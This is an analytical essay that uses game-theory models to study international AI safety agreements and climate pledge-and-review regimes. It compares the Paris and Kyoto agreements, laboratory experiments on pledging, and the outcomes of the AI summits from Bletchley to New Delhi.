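Suppose two countries can label AI-generated images in format A or format B, and software built for one format cannot read the other. Each country gets a payoff of 3 if they use the same format and 1 if they do not. Once both use A, a country that switches alone drops from 3 to 1, so neither has a reason to switch and the agreement needs no court or inspectors. Shared definitions, such as the OECD's definition of an AI system, work in much the same way.

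Reaching agreement can still be hard. If companies in one country already use format A and companies in the other use format B, each government will want its own format to be chosen. The country whose format is chosen might get 4 and the other 2. The governments may argue for years, but once they agree, the country with 2 has no reason to break the agreement, because it would then get only 1.

Martin, in *Interests, power, and multilateralism* (published online in 2009), argues that multilateral organisations can be an efficient solution to coordination problems like this one, but not to collaboration problems, where states are tempted to break their word. Barrett (2016), in *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation*, likewise found that states coordinate fairly easily but struggle to enforce cooperation. This may help explain why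 the OECD's definition spread into binding laws, since a government gives up little by sharing a definition. A shared definition also does little for safety by itself, because countries can coordinate on a weak test as easily as on a good one.

### Free-riding

A rule that makes developers delay a model until they have tested it for dangerous capabilities could lead to free-riding. Suppose there are two countries, and each one that adopts the rule loses 4 through lost sales and slower progress but gives both countries 3 by making accidents less likely. If both adopt it, each gets 3 + 3 − 4 = 2. If neither does, each gets 0. If only one does, it gets 3 − 4 = −1, while the other gets 3 and loses nothing.

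This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each country gains 1 by being lax, whatever the other does. It gets 3 instead of 2 if the other is strict, and 0 instead of −1 if the other is lax. Both are therefore lax and get 0, although both would get 2 if they were strict.

The problem persists when more countries take part. With ten strict countries, each gets 10 × 3 − 4 = 26, but any one of them could get 9 × 3 = 27 by dropping out. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad 2024), a survey of the theory of climate agreements, shows that at most three countries join voluntarily in a standard model. Larger coalitions are possible under other assumptions, for example if countries expect that leaving would make others leave too.

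The dilemma depends on a country's own benefit (3) being smaller than its cost (4). If better tools cut the cost of testing to 2, a country would gain 1 by adopting the rule alone. California and New York passed frontier safety laws without waiting for other countries. Their legislators may have expected large benefits at home, but the costs are also fairly low because developers write much of their own safety frameworks.

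Trade penalties can change the game too. If a strict country could restrict trade so that a lax partner lost 2, abstaining alone would bring 3 − 2 = 1, which is less than the 2 from joint strictness. A country would still not benefit from being strict alone, so both could end up strict or both lax. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) similarly finds that linking a public good to trade at best produces a coordination game. The European Commission can put pressure on foreign developers by restricting a model's access to the EU market, but this does not penalize countries with lax laws. A company could follow EU rules for the models it sells in Europe and ignore them for models it keeps elsewhere.

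### Weakest links

Some rules protect nobody unless every relevant country has them. An example would be a ban on publishing the weights of a model that can help make biological weapons. The weights are the files that contain the trained model. If one country allows their publication, people everywhere can download them.

Suppose each country gains 6 if both are strict and nothing otherwise, and being strict still reduces a country's payoff by 4. If both are strict, each gets 2, and a country that became lax would get 0. If both are lax, each gets 0, and a country that became strict alone would get −4. Both situations are stable because neither country would gain by switching alone. This is a version of the stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone.

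Each country lacks assurance, meaning good reason to believe that the other will be strict. If a government puts the chance of this at p, strictness brings it 2p − 4(1 − p) on average, which is positive only if p is above two thirds. This threshold is harder to reach when many countries have to comply. If a government considers each of nine others 95% likely to comply, and their decisions are independent, the chance that all nine do is about 63%. That is below two thirds, so the government would stay lax. An agreement among the few countries that can build the most dangerous models would be much easier to sustain.

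A rule's legal form is a poor guide to the type of problem it addresses, because one law can address several types. *The AI Governance Arms Race* (Csernatoni, 2024) sorts AI initiatives into groups such as principles, binding laws, voluntary codes and technical standards. The EU's duty to report serious incidents, for example, is a binding law that helps European regulators, which partly offsets its burden. Foreign regulators can free-ride on any lessons that the EU publishes. If they collect reports of their own, all the regulators gain from a common format, and they could probably agree on the format long before they agreed on the duty.

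### How quickly others must find a breach

Countries deal with one another repeatedly, so each can make its own strictness depend on the others'. In the free-riding example, suppose both countries start out strict, and each threatens to become lax forever if it finds the other breaking the rule. Finding a breach takes k periods, during which the cheating country gets 3 per period and the other stays strict. A breach could plausibly go unnoticed for a while in AI safety, where the benefit of strictness is a lower risk of disaster, which nobody can observe directly.

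Governments usually value later benefits less than immediate ones. A discount factor d of 0.8 means that a benefit in the next period counts for 80% of the same benefit now. The two options are then worth:

- Keeping the rule: 2 + 2d + 2d² + … = 2/(1 − d)
- Cheating: 3 for k periods, then 0 forever, which comes to 3(1 − d^k)/(1 − d)

Cooperation holds if the first is at least as large as the second. That requires 2 ≥ 3(1 − d^k), which simplifies to d^k ≥ 1/3. At d = 0.8, a delay of four periods meets this condition (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41), but a delay of five falls just short (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.328).

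| Discount factor | Longest delay that cooperation survives |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 period |
| 0.8 | 4 periods |
| 0.9 | 10 periods |
| 0.95 | 21 periods |

The threat is partly believable, because a country with a lax partner does better by being lax itself. But permanent laxity hurts both countries, so they would be tempted to resume cooperation. Harstad therefore also considers temporary punishments. With the payoffs above and d = 0.8, one period of joint laxity is enough to deter a breach that others discover after one period. If the breach stays hidden for four periods, the punishment has to last six.

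Verification (checking compliance by means that others can trust) has to be quick, but it does not have to be perfect. At d = 0.8, an inspection system that finds every breach after five periods fails. A system with a one-in-eight chance of catching the cheat in each period is just good enough, because from the first period the cheat risks losing everything. Harstad draws a similar lesson for climate treaties, where better monitoring makes deeper emissions cuts possible.

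The length of a period depends on how fast the technology moves and how soon governments expect the competition to be decided. If a period is three months, five periods are 15 months, which is less than the two years a party to the Council of Europe's AI convention has to submit its first report. A discount factor of 0.8 per quarter would be extreme in most policy areas, since a benefit a year away would count for only 41% of its full value. It would be less so for a government that expects a rival to gain a decisive lead within a few years.

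Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, found a comparable limit in a more detailed model of two AI firms. Each firm chooses how fast to develop while safety knowledge improves at a fixed pace. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both face a risk of a disaster that ends their profits. Each sees the other's progress only after a lag, when the other deploys a model. If the risk is low, the firms race however short the lag is. If the risk is intermediate, mutual restraint can last only if the lag is short enough, and if the risk is high, it can last with any lag. An outside evaluator with access to unreleased models could shorten the lag.

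Faster detection can also discourage firms from stopping. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by the same economists, models two firms that can stop development for good, but each suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. If a firm can quickly see whether its rival has stopped, it may prefer to wait for the rival to go first. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can therefore prevent an outcome in which both stop early, which becomes possible again only when detection is faster still. When trust is low, the firms always race until disaster occurs.

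### Is competition over frontier AI free-riding?

Researchers disagree about which of these games describes the competition to build the most capable AI. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. But racing often means skipping safe practices, so the same decision could be modelled as either game.

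Leopold Aschenbrenner made a well-known case for the pessimistic view in 2024, arguing that being months behind could mean being behind permanently, so any arms control agreement would be very unstable (quoted in the 2026 forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*). *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) presents a formal version, in which a country's security is its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's. In this model, a country that slows down for safety loses security if its rival keeps going.

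That formula has no term for a catastrophe that hits both countries, so it leaves out the main reason for restraint. It also does not always produce a prisoner's dilemma. If two equally capable countries both advance by one unit, each one's security changes by 1 − ψ. When ψ is below 1, both become more secure by their own measure, so neither would want a mutual slowdown.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the think tank RAND, shows more clearly what the disagreement depends on. In its model, two countries compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could replace people in most tasks. Each can develop it at a normal pace or accelerate by spending less on safety. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss c.

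Suppose that arriving first is worth 10 and arriving second is worth 2, and that accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 75%. The gain from accelerating alone is then 0.25 × (10 − 2) = 2. If c is 1, each country accelerates whatever the other does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is 3, neither country wants to accelerate first, and the game is a stag hunt, but a country that expects its rival to accelerate will still accelerate too.

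Several authors believe the risks are high enough to make the AI race a stag hunt. Katzke and Futerman (2024) call the race to superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability, a "trust dilemma". *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) assigns each country a payoff of 5 if neither races, but only 3 to a country that races alone. These payoffs rest on the judgement that winning would be dangerous for the winner too, so someone who thinks the risk is small would choose different numbers.

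The 2026 post calculates how large the risk of disaster has to be for building superintelligence alone to be worse than joint restraint. If neither side builds it, both get 0. If one side builds it alone, that side wins W with probability 1 − q and suffers a disaster of size D with probability q. Building alone is therefore worse than joint restraint when q is above W/(W + D). If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. How bad it would be to lose the race doesn't change this threshold, but it does affect how much a country fears being the only one to stop, and so how much assurance it needs that the other side will stop too.

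Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a more hopeful result. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest with little technical uncertainty, their formulas give these outcomes:

- If a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, both race.
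- Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, both pause if each trusts the other to pause.
- Above about 8.9 times, each pauses even if the other races.

The last case belongs with rules that leave a country better off on balance. At the same 15% risk, joint restraint in the forum post's model becomes stable only if a disaster is at least about 5.7 times as bad as winning is good. The difference arises mainly because a pause in Roussel and colleagues' model leaves each state a chance of winning safely later, while in the post both sides give up the prize. A temporary pause should therefore be easier to sustain than a permanent ban, if governments believe it is temporary.

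Competition may also fit neither type. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players get 2 each per round if both develop unsafely and 1 each if both develop safely. Game theorists call this a deadlock, because the players have no shared interest in restraint. But the risk of losing everything builds up over the race. Two safe players each earn 59 over the whole race, and two unsafe players each earn 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster, so joint safety is better only if the risk exceeds about 13%. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also considers accumulating risks and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation between the United States and China.

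These models are logically compatible. They differ mainly in what they assume about how bad a catastrophe would be, how likely it is and what a country gives up by waiting. Nobody has measured these quantities, so there is no good reason to be confident either way about whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) rightly notes that its case for treating AI governance as a dilemma is "argued, not derived", and that the real problem may be assurance.

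### What the models leave out

Most of the models assume that both players agree about the risk. Suppose that in the RAND example one government believes c is 3 and the other believes it is 1. The second will accelerate whatever the first does, and the first, knowing this, will accelerate too. Verification would not help, because the second government would not want to stop even if it were sure the first had. The two governments would first need to agree on the evidence about risk.

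The models also simplify the players and their options. Abraham and colleagues assume that exactly one of two identical countries will develop AGI. Roussel and colleagues allow only a single choice between racing and pausing, with no option to continue more carefully. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes that developers learn about safety at a fixed rate, although governments could raise it by funding more research.

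Competition within a country can matter as much as competition between countries. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread across more firms, the firms devote a larger share to speed. Above a certain number of firms, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Policies on mergers or computing resources can reduce the danger in some cases, so a country that is home to most of the leading firms could address part of it without a treaty.

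Finally, the countries in these games have fixed preferences, but real governments change. A president who leaves office in two years may care much less about later benefits than the country does. In the repeated game above, that means a lower discount factor, so other countries would have to find breaches sooner for the president to keep the agreement.

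## How pledge-and-review agreements work

In a pledge-and-review agreement, countries set their own pledges, report on their progress, let others review it, and renew their pledges at fixed intervals. The best-known example is the Paris Agreement of December 2015 on climate change, and several proposals for AI would copy it. Countries have an incentive to free-ride on each other's emissions cuts, as they would with a costly testing rule for AI models. The Paris Agreement has no penalty for a country that does too little, so its record is a test of how much pledges can achieve against free-riding without enforcement.

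### The five parts of the Paris Agreement

1. Each party writes its own pledge, known as its nationally determined contribution. In 2015 Norway pledged to cut its emissions by 40%, and the United States by 26–28%.
2. The pledges have a common unit of account, tonnes of CO₂ equivalent. It expresses every greenhouse gas as the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming.
3. Parties report regularly on their emissions and on their progress towards their pledges.
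4. Outside experts and other governments review those reports.
5. Every five years, each party submits a new pledge.

Even with a common unit, pledges under the Paris Agreement are hard to compare. Harstad (2020) points out in *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining* that each party chose its own base year, which was 1990 for the EU and 2005 for the United States. Several developing countries promised to cut emissions per unit of GDP, so their total emissions can still rise if their economies grow fast enough. China also promised to get about 20% of its energy from non-fossil sources by 2030. Analysts have to convert all these pledges into tonnes before they can compare the total with the agreement's goal of keeping warming well below 2°C and pursuing efforts to limit it to 1.5°C.

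*Under What Conditions Does International Review Alter National Policy?* (Hale 2017) describes three strands of review. Under Article 13, technical experts examine how each party is carrying out its pledge and identify areas for improvement, and the party then discusses its progress with other governments. Article 14 provides for a "global stocktake" of the parties' collective progress, which does not single out any party. Article 15 sets up an expert committee to help parties meet their obligations in a "facilitative" and "non-punitive" way. Under rules the parties adopted in 2018, the Article 13 experts can tell a government that it is behind on its target, but they may not judge whether its pledge is adequate.

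The agreement is a treaty, and some of its duties are binding. Under Article 4, each party "shall prepare, communicate and maintain" successive pledges "that it intends to achieve", and must pursue domestic measures aimed at achieving them. It must also submit its reports, but it has no legal duty to reach its target. A country therefore breaches the treaty if it never submits a pledge, but not if it submits a weak one, makes some effort to meet it and falls short.

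Even the binding duties depend on goodwill. New pledges were due in February 2025, but there was no fine for missing the deadline. Under a third of the parties had submitted theirs by the end of September, according to NewClimate Institute's *The Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025).

### Kyoto's negotiated targets

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 was a top-down agreement. Governments bargained over one another's targets, and each concession depended on the others. The United States accepted an emissions cut of 7% from 1990 levels, more than it had wanted. The average target was a cut of about 5%. The targets were legally binding, but only 37 countries had one for the first period, which ended in 2012.

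The United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, and Australia took ten years to do so. Canada ratified it, fell far behind its target and withdrew in 2011. The other 36 countries all met their targets, according to a study that Harstad cites. This was partly because the United States and Canada, the two countries most likely to miss their targets, were no longer included. Seven of the original signatories, including Japan and Russia, declined to take on targets for a second period.

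Keohane and Oppenheimer's *Paris* (2016) identifies three flaws in the Kyoto process. First, climate conferences decided by consensus, so a few small states could block a text that the large emitters supported. Second, negotiators agreed on precise targets with little input from domestic politics, and some governments then could not get them accepted at home. Third, developing countries had no targets, even though emissions in China and India were growing quickly. This gave American opponents of the protocol a good argument, since China was also a trade competitor.

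The Paris Agreement dealt with the second and third flaws by letting every country, rich or poor, set its own target. Economists disagreed about whether this was progress. Christian Gollier and Jean Tirole called pledge and review "completely inadequate" in 2015.

### Harstad's model

Harstad's paper, which the *Economic Journal* published in 2023, accepts much of that criticism but argues that it overlooks participation. In the model, each member i of an agreement chooses the pledge that maximises

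Uᵢ + w × (the sum of Uⱼ over all other members j)

Here Uᵢ is the member's own payoff compared with having no agreement, and Uⱼ is the payoff of another member. The weight w measures how much members take one another's interests into account. At w = 1, each member values a benefit to another country as much as a benefit to itself, which is how Harstad approximates the Kyoto negotiations. At w = 0, each member ignores the others' interests. Pledge and review has a low w between these two values.

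Leaving out a constant for future rounds, the payoff is

Uᵢ = a × (the sum of the other members' pledges) − (b/2) × xᵢ²

The pledge xᵢ measures only the effort that a country makes beyond what would already suit it. The benefit to a country from one unit of another member's effort is a, and b determines how quickly a country's own costs rise. If there are n members, one more unit of effort costs member i an extra b × xᵢ and brings a to each of the n − 1 others, which i values at w × a. Setting the cost equal to the benefit gives the pledge:

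xᵢ = w × (n − 1) × a/b

For a given number of members, pledges are therefore proportional to w. If a and b are both 1 and there are 37 members, each member pledges 36 when w is 1 and about 0.37 when w is 1/97.

But the number of members also depends on w. A country that leaves saves the cost of its own pledge, but the remaining members lower theirs because they have one fewer member to consider. Staying is worthwhile only if the number of members, n, is at most 1 + 2/w. When w = 1, the limit is three, the same small coalition found in other models of climate treaties. When w = 1/97, the limit is 195, roughly the number of parties to the Paris Agreement.

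Far more than three countries had targets under Kyoto. Harstad explains this by assuming that some countries are "committed", meaning they take part whatever the weight. EU members, for instance, cannot easily opt out of a treaty that the rest of the EU has joined. The table shows Harstad's example for different numbers of committed countries, with a and b still equal to 1.

| Type of agreement | w | Members | Pledge of each | Total | Payoff of each member |
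|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiated, no committed countries | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Negotiated, 28 committed | 1 | 28 | 27 | 756 | 364.5 |
| Negotiated, 37 committed | 1 | 37 | 36 | 1,332 | 648 |
| Pledge and review | 1/97 | 195 | 2 | 390 | 386 |

With no committed countries, pledge and review is much better, because each member pledges the same amount as in the negotiated treaty and there are 65 times as many members. With 37 committed countries, as in the 1990s, those countries do better under a negotiated treaty (648 against 386). If their number falls to 28 or fewer, they prefer pledge and review, because the negotiated treaty then gives them at most 364.5. Harstad suggests this may be why governments chose a negotiated treaty in 1997 and pledge and review in 2015.

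The table also shows that switching to pledge and review can be bad for the climate. When 28 committed countries switch, they become slightly better off because each does much less, but total effort falls from 756 to 390. Countries outside a negotiated treaty contribute nothing and benefit from the total effort, so they would welcome the switch only if there were 20 or fewer committed countries (20 × 19 = 380, just under 386). Harstad concludes more generally that committed countries switch too soon from the world's point of view. This would fit many developing countries' preference for keeping Kyoto.

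### Why compliance is easier to sustain

If cooperation ends for good once any member breaks its pledge, the formula for pledges and the compliance condition in Harstad's survey together imply that a member keeps its pledge when its discount factor is at least w/2. A negotiated treaty then needs a discount factor of at least 0.5, while pledge and review with w = 1/97 needs only about 0.005. A member of the 195-country agreement saves a cost of 2 by cheating and risks losing benefits of 388 in every later period. Governments that negotiate deeper cuts need other ways to deter cheating, and Harstad suggests this is why Kyoto's targets were legally binding.

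The threat behind this calculation, that 194 countries would give up their climate pledges because one broke its own, is hard to believe. When the United States, one of the largest emitters, left the Paris Agreement, the other parties kept it going. Countries that keep their pledges more likely do so because the pledges are easy to keep or because breaking them would cause trouble at home.

Renewal also gives members a reason to comply. If a treaty simply expired, no member would have a reason to comply in the last period, since there would be no later cooperation to lose. Knowing this, members would have no reason to comply in the period before either, and so on back to the start. The promise of another round prevents this. If rounds are long, pledges become outdated as technology improves, but if they are short, a country that invests in clean energy can expect the others to ask more of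 it in the next round, so it invests less. In the model, the best round length does not depend on w or on the number of members, which is consistent with the five-year rounds in both Kyoto and Paris.

### Where the weight comes from

In *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining*, an earlier version of the paper, Harstad (2018) used a bargaining game to derive w, the weight a country's pledge gives to other countries' interests. All countries announce their pledges at once, and if any of them rejects the package, everyone has to wait before trying again. If each country knows exactly how patient the others are, they all pledge what they would have done anyway, so w is 0. If a country is unsure, it has a reason to pledge a little more, to reduce the risk that another country finds the package too weak and holds up the deal. Under fairly standard assumptions about that uncertainty, w stays below one half,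 and it is close to zero when the uncertainty is small.

The model explains the switch from Kyoto to Paris, but this is weak evidence that the model is right. Harstad chose w = 1/97 because it produces 195 members, so the high participation in Paris does not confirm the model. Countries in the model are also identical apart from their starting points and whether they are committed, whereas a few large emitters affect the climate far more than the rest. And there have been only two global climate agreements of this kind, which Harstad acknowledges in his survey is too few to learn much from.

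### Keohane and Oppenheimer's warning

Keohane and Oppenheimer wrote that governments reached agreement in Paris by accepting vague obligations and a great deal of discretion. They predicted that many governments would be tempted to use this vagueness and discretion "to limit the scope or intensity of their proposed actions".

One argument about pledge-and-review agreements rests on reciprocity. When countries negotiate, each gives something up in return for a concession, and afterwards each can withdraw benefits from a partner that breaks its word. Under a trade agreement, a country can raise tariffs against the offender, and its own exporters may support the move. Climate agreements lack this option because nobody can withhold a stable climate from one country. The remaining options are trade sanctions, which also hurt companies in the country that imposes them, or a threat to cut emissions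 less. The EU could not make that threat credible because it had already committed itself to large cuts and its voters wanted them.

Pledge and review weakens reciprocity in the negotiations as well, since no country's pledge depends on anyone else's. Keohane and Oppenheimer therefore expected the agreement's effect to come mainly through domestic politics. Campaigners, companies and opposition parties can hold a government to its international pledge, and they may succeed where foreign governments have no leverage. Human rights treaties sometimes work this way. For this to happen, people in the country must care about the pledge and be free to say so. The pledge must also be specific enough to check, as must promises in national strategies.

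### Testing review in the laboratory

Experiments can compare groups with and without a review, though they cannot reproduce domestic politics. In *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2016) recruited 195 students in Germany to play for money in groups of five. Each player had 5 black chips worth €0.10 each and 15 red chips worth €1 each, and could keep or contribute them. Each player received €0.05 for every chip the group contributed. If the group contributed 50 or fewer of its 100 chips, a "catastrophe" was certain and cost each player €20. Above 50 chips, the risk fell steadily to zero at 100.

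The game is a prisoner's dilemma. Once a group has contributed 60 chips, contributing one more red chip costs its owner €1. It pays each player €0.05 and lowers the risk of losing €20 by two percentage points, which is worth another €0.40. The owner gets back €0.45, while the whole group gets €2.25. Each player would end up with €24 if everyone contributed everything, and with €14.50 if nobody contributed.

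The players proposed a group target, announced individual pledges and then contributed in two stages. Neither the targets nor the pledges were binding. In three of the four versions of the game, players also graded one another from 1 to 6, as in German schools, either after the pledges, between the two contribution stages, or at the end.

In every version, average pledges fell short of the target and average contributions fell short of the pledges. Grading led players to pledge more but had much less effect on what they gave. Contributions rose most when players expected grades at the end. They were 19% higher than in the version without grades, and the average risk of catastrophe fell from 84% to 62%. But each version had about ten groups, so the difference in contributions could be due to chance (p = 0.11). The other two kinds of review had no significant effect on contributions.

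The grades were sensible. Players who graded at the midpoint judged others by what they had given and disregarded what they had pledged. At the end, they marked people down for promising a lot and giving little. The review identified the free-riders fairly well but did little to change how much people gave.

### Peer evaluation against financial penalties

*Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment* (Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim, 2025) reports a newer experiment that added money to the review. In it, 371 participants in Singapore played 18 rounds in groups of three. Each chose how much to produce, from 0 to 40 units, and earned 12 points per unit unless a disaster wiped out the round's earnings. The probability of disaster was the group's total production divided by 100, then squared. Purely selfish players would produce 25.8 units each, with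 a disaster risk of 60%. The best result for the group was 19.2 units each, with a risk of 33%.

After three rounds without an agreement, some groups began to make pledges. Members proposed their own production limits, voted on the package and then decided individually whether to join, much as governments ratify a treaty. The pledges lasted three rounds before renewal. In some groups, members who had joined lost 8 points for each unit above their limit. Some groups also had peer evaluation, in which players awarded one another reputation points. The researchers had a tree planted in the winner's name.

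| Version | Average production | Joined | Pledged less than their earlier production | Kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 23.5 | – | – | – |
| Peer evaluation only | 23.2 | – | – | – |
| Pledges | 23.6 | 85% | 33% | 90% |
| Pledges and peer evaluation | 23.5 | 89% | 16% | 94% |
| Pledges and penalties | 24.0 | 80% | 19% | 98% |
| Pledges, penalties and peer evaluation | 23.6 | 67% | 13% | 96% |

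Average production was almost the same in all six versions. Most players joined and nearly all of them kept their pledges, but the pledges required very little. The average limit was between 25.4 and 26.3 units, more than players without any agreement produced. Penalties improved compliance but not the group's results, because players could avoid them by pledging less or staying out. In the groups without penalties, peer evaluation seemed to make pledges less ambitious, though this result is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

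In this experiment, risk did not fall even with 98% compliance with the agreement, a figure that a government would probably report as a success.

In Harstad's model, the main advantage of pledge and review is that it attracts more countries. Neither experiment tests this, because the groups of three or five players had nobody else to attract. The players also had no voters or campaigners to answer to, and in Singapore they earned about S$10.70 for half an hour's work. The results are more informative about how people choose a pledge when ambition is voluntary. Del Ponte and colleagues also cite an experiment in which groups that proposed one common commitment contributed more than groups whose members each made their own, although that experiment had no comparison group without commitments.

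### The climate record

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) reports each year on the gap between countries' pledges and what the Paris goals require. Around two thirds of countries had submitted new pledges by the latest report, dated 21 October 2026, according to UNEP's summary in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). Warming of more than 1.5°C is now unavoidable, so UNEP measured the pledges against a path on which warming peaks at 1.7–1.8°C and returns to 1.5°C by 2100.

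| Cut compared with 2025 emissions | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| New pledges, if countries carry them out in full | 5–8% | 11–15% |
| Path that returns to 1.5°C | 18% | 45% |

Even on the most generous reading, the pledges would achieve only a third of the cut needed by 2035. Emissions that year would still be 16 billion tonnes of CO₂ equivalent above the level needed, a gap equal to more than a quarter of the world's emissions in 2025.

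Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026) reports that current policies would lead to 2.8°C of warming this century, and the pledges to 2.6°C. Governments therefore have not yet adopted all the policies their pledges require, and PBL's *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* shows that the G20 countries were collectively off track for their 2030 targets. But fully meeting the pledges would lower projected warming by only 0.2°C, so most of the gap between projected warming and the Paris goals comes from pledges that are too weak.

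The climate scientist Rogelj (2026) makes a similar point about individual countries. Many need stronger policies to meet their pledges, and those on track have typically set targets weaker than what current trends would achieve anyway. Most of the players in Singapore likewise pledged no less than they were already producing.

Renewing pledges every five years should make each round stronger than the last, but the latest round has done little so far to lower projected warming. In UNEP's 2025 report, projected warming under the pledges fell from 2.6–2.8°C to 2.3–2.5°C. According to the abstract in the University of Oxford's *Emissions Gap Report 2025*, changes in method account for 0.1°C of that drop and the American withdrawal is expected to cancel another 0.1°C, so the new pledges themselves had "barely moved the needle". A year later, with many more pledges submitted, the projection was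 back at 2.6°C.

### Why the agreement's own effect is hard to isolate

Global emissions grew by an average of 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015 and by 0.8% a year from 2016, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). The slowdown coincides with the adoption of the Paris Agreement, but other events may help explain it. The earlier period includes the fastest years of China's industrial growth, and the later one includes the pandemic. Barrett and Dannenberg note that nobody can observe what emissions would have been without the agreement.

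Changes in technology also make it hard to isolate the effect of the pledges. Since 2015, solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts. Part of this growth came from national policies, some of which governments may have adopted because of their pledges. Much of it came from falling prices, which would have led countries to build solar farms with or without a treaty. Prices probably also influenced the pledges, since cheap solar power made it easier for governments to promise large cuts.

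UNEP credits the Paris Agreement with lowering projected warming, according to *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (Balkan Green Energy News). But the agreement may not account for the whole fall, because projections also change for other reasons, including changes in the modelling.

A high compliance rate does not show that an agreement changed what countries do. Hale distinguishes compliance, which means doing what an agreement requires, from cooperation, which means changing policy in a way that also benefits others. Countries usually comply with their treaties, but they may choose treaties that require little beyond what they would have done anyway. This effect is even stronger in the Paris Agreement, because each country decides both whether to join and what its target will be. A country that misses an ambitious target can also cut its emissions by more than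 a country that meets an easy one.

Researchers could learn more by studying particular decisions. If review works, governments that receive critical findings should strengthen their policies more than similar governments that do not. Internal documents might also show whether ministers raised a target because of other countries' pledges. Such studies have little material yet because the first reports under Article 13 were due only at the end of 2024.

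## International pledges on AI

No international arrangement on AI has all five parts of pledge and review. At four summits since 2023, governments have mostly issued joint statements, which contain no individual pledges to review. The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, has a reporting scheme, but AI developers write the reports. The United Nations held its first dialogue on AI governance in July 2026, and its main product was a summary of the discussion.

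| Arrangement | Who promised | What they promised | Individual or collective | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | To study frontier risks together and develop their own policies | Collective | Nobody |
| Seoul, May 2024 (governments) | 27 nations | To develop shared thresholds for severe risks | Collective | Nobody |
| Seoul, May 2024 (companies) | 16 companies, later 20 | To publish safety frameworks and stay within their own risk thresholds | Individual | Outside researchers, unofficially |
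| Paris, February 2025 | Dozens of countries, without the US and UK | General priorities for inclusive and sustainable AI | Collective | Nobody |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency | Nothing concrete | Collective | Nobody |
| G7 Hiroshima reporting scheme | Developers that choose to take part | To report on how they follow a code of conduct | Individual | Outside researchers, unofficially |
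| UN Global Dialogue, July 2026 | Nobody | Nothing | – | – |

### Bletchley and Seoul

In the Bletchley Declaration, governments resolved to build "respective risk-based policies" while "recognising our approaches may differ". A country could keep that promise with almost any policy. The published text sets up no body to check on progress, and its only deadline is for the next meeting.

The governments also resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of frontier risks. This led to the first International AI Safety Report, which 96 experts wrote and the UK released in January 2025 (Perlo, *After Paris*, 2025). The second, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), followed a year later. This promise was probably easier to keep because a joint report costs governments little and does not require them to restrain their companies.

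The Seoul summit had a narrower group of leaders and more specific aims. Ten countries and the EU, but not China, signed *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), which the Australian government republished. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, ministers from 27 nations then agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, such as the point at which a model gives too much help with building biological or chemical weapons. These thresholds could have given countries a common measure for later pledges, but the New Delhi declaration, two summits later, does not mention them, and companies have continued to set their own.

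### Paris and New Delhi

France and India co-chaired the Paris summit, which widened the agenda to include AI's demand for energy and water and its usefulness in less widely spoken languages. China signed the final statement, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President Vance complained of "hand-wringing about safety", while the British government objected that the text was unclear about global governance and did too little on national security.

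The New Delhi declaration attracted far more support. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Russia and Iran among the endorsers. However, it requires very little of them. Governments "take note of" or "recognize" initiatives such as a charter on access to AI resources and a shared collection of tools for trustworthy AI. The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses the word "safety". Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported, fairly, that it contained no concrete commitments.

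During the summit Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, repeated that the United States would "totally reject global governance of AI". The United States probably endorsed the New Delhi declaration because the subject had changed since the Paris statement, which it turned down. The new declaration promotes the wide adoption of AI, which suits a government that used the summit to advertise American chips, cloud services and models. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggests that the endorsement may instead show some openness to voluntary, non-binding cooperation, but the Paris statement was not binding either.

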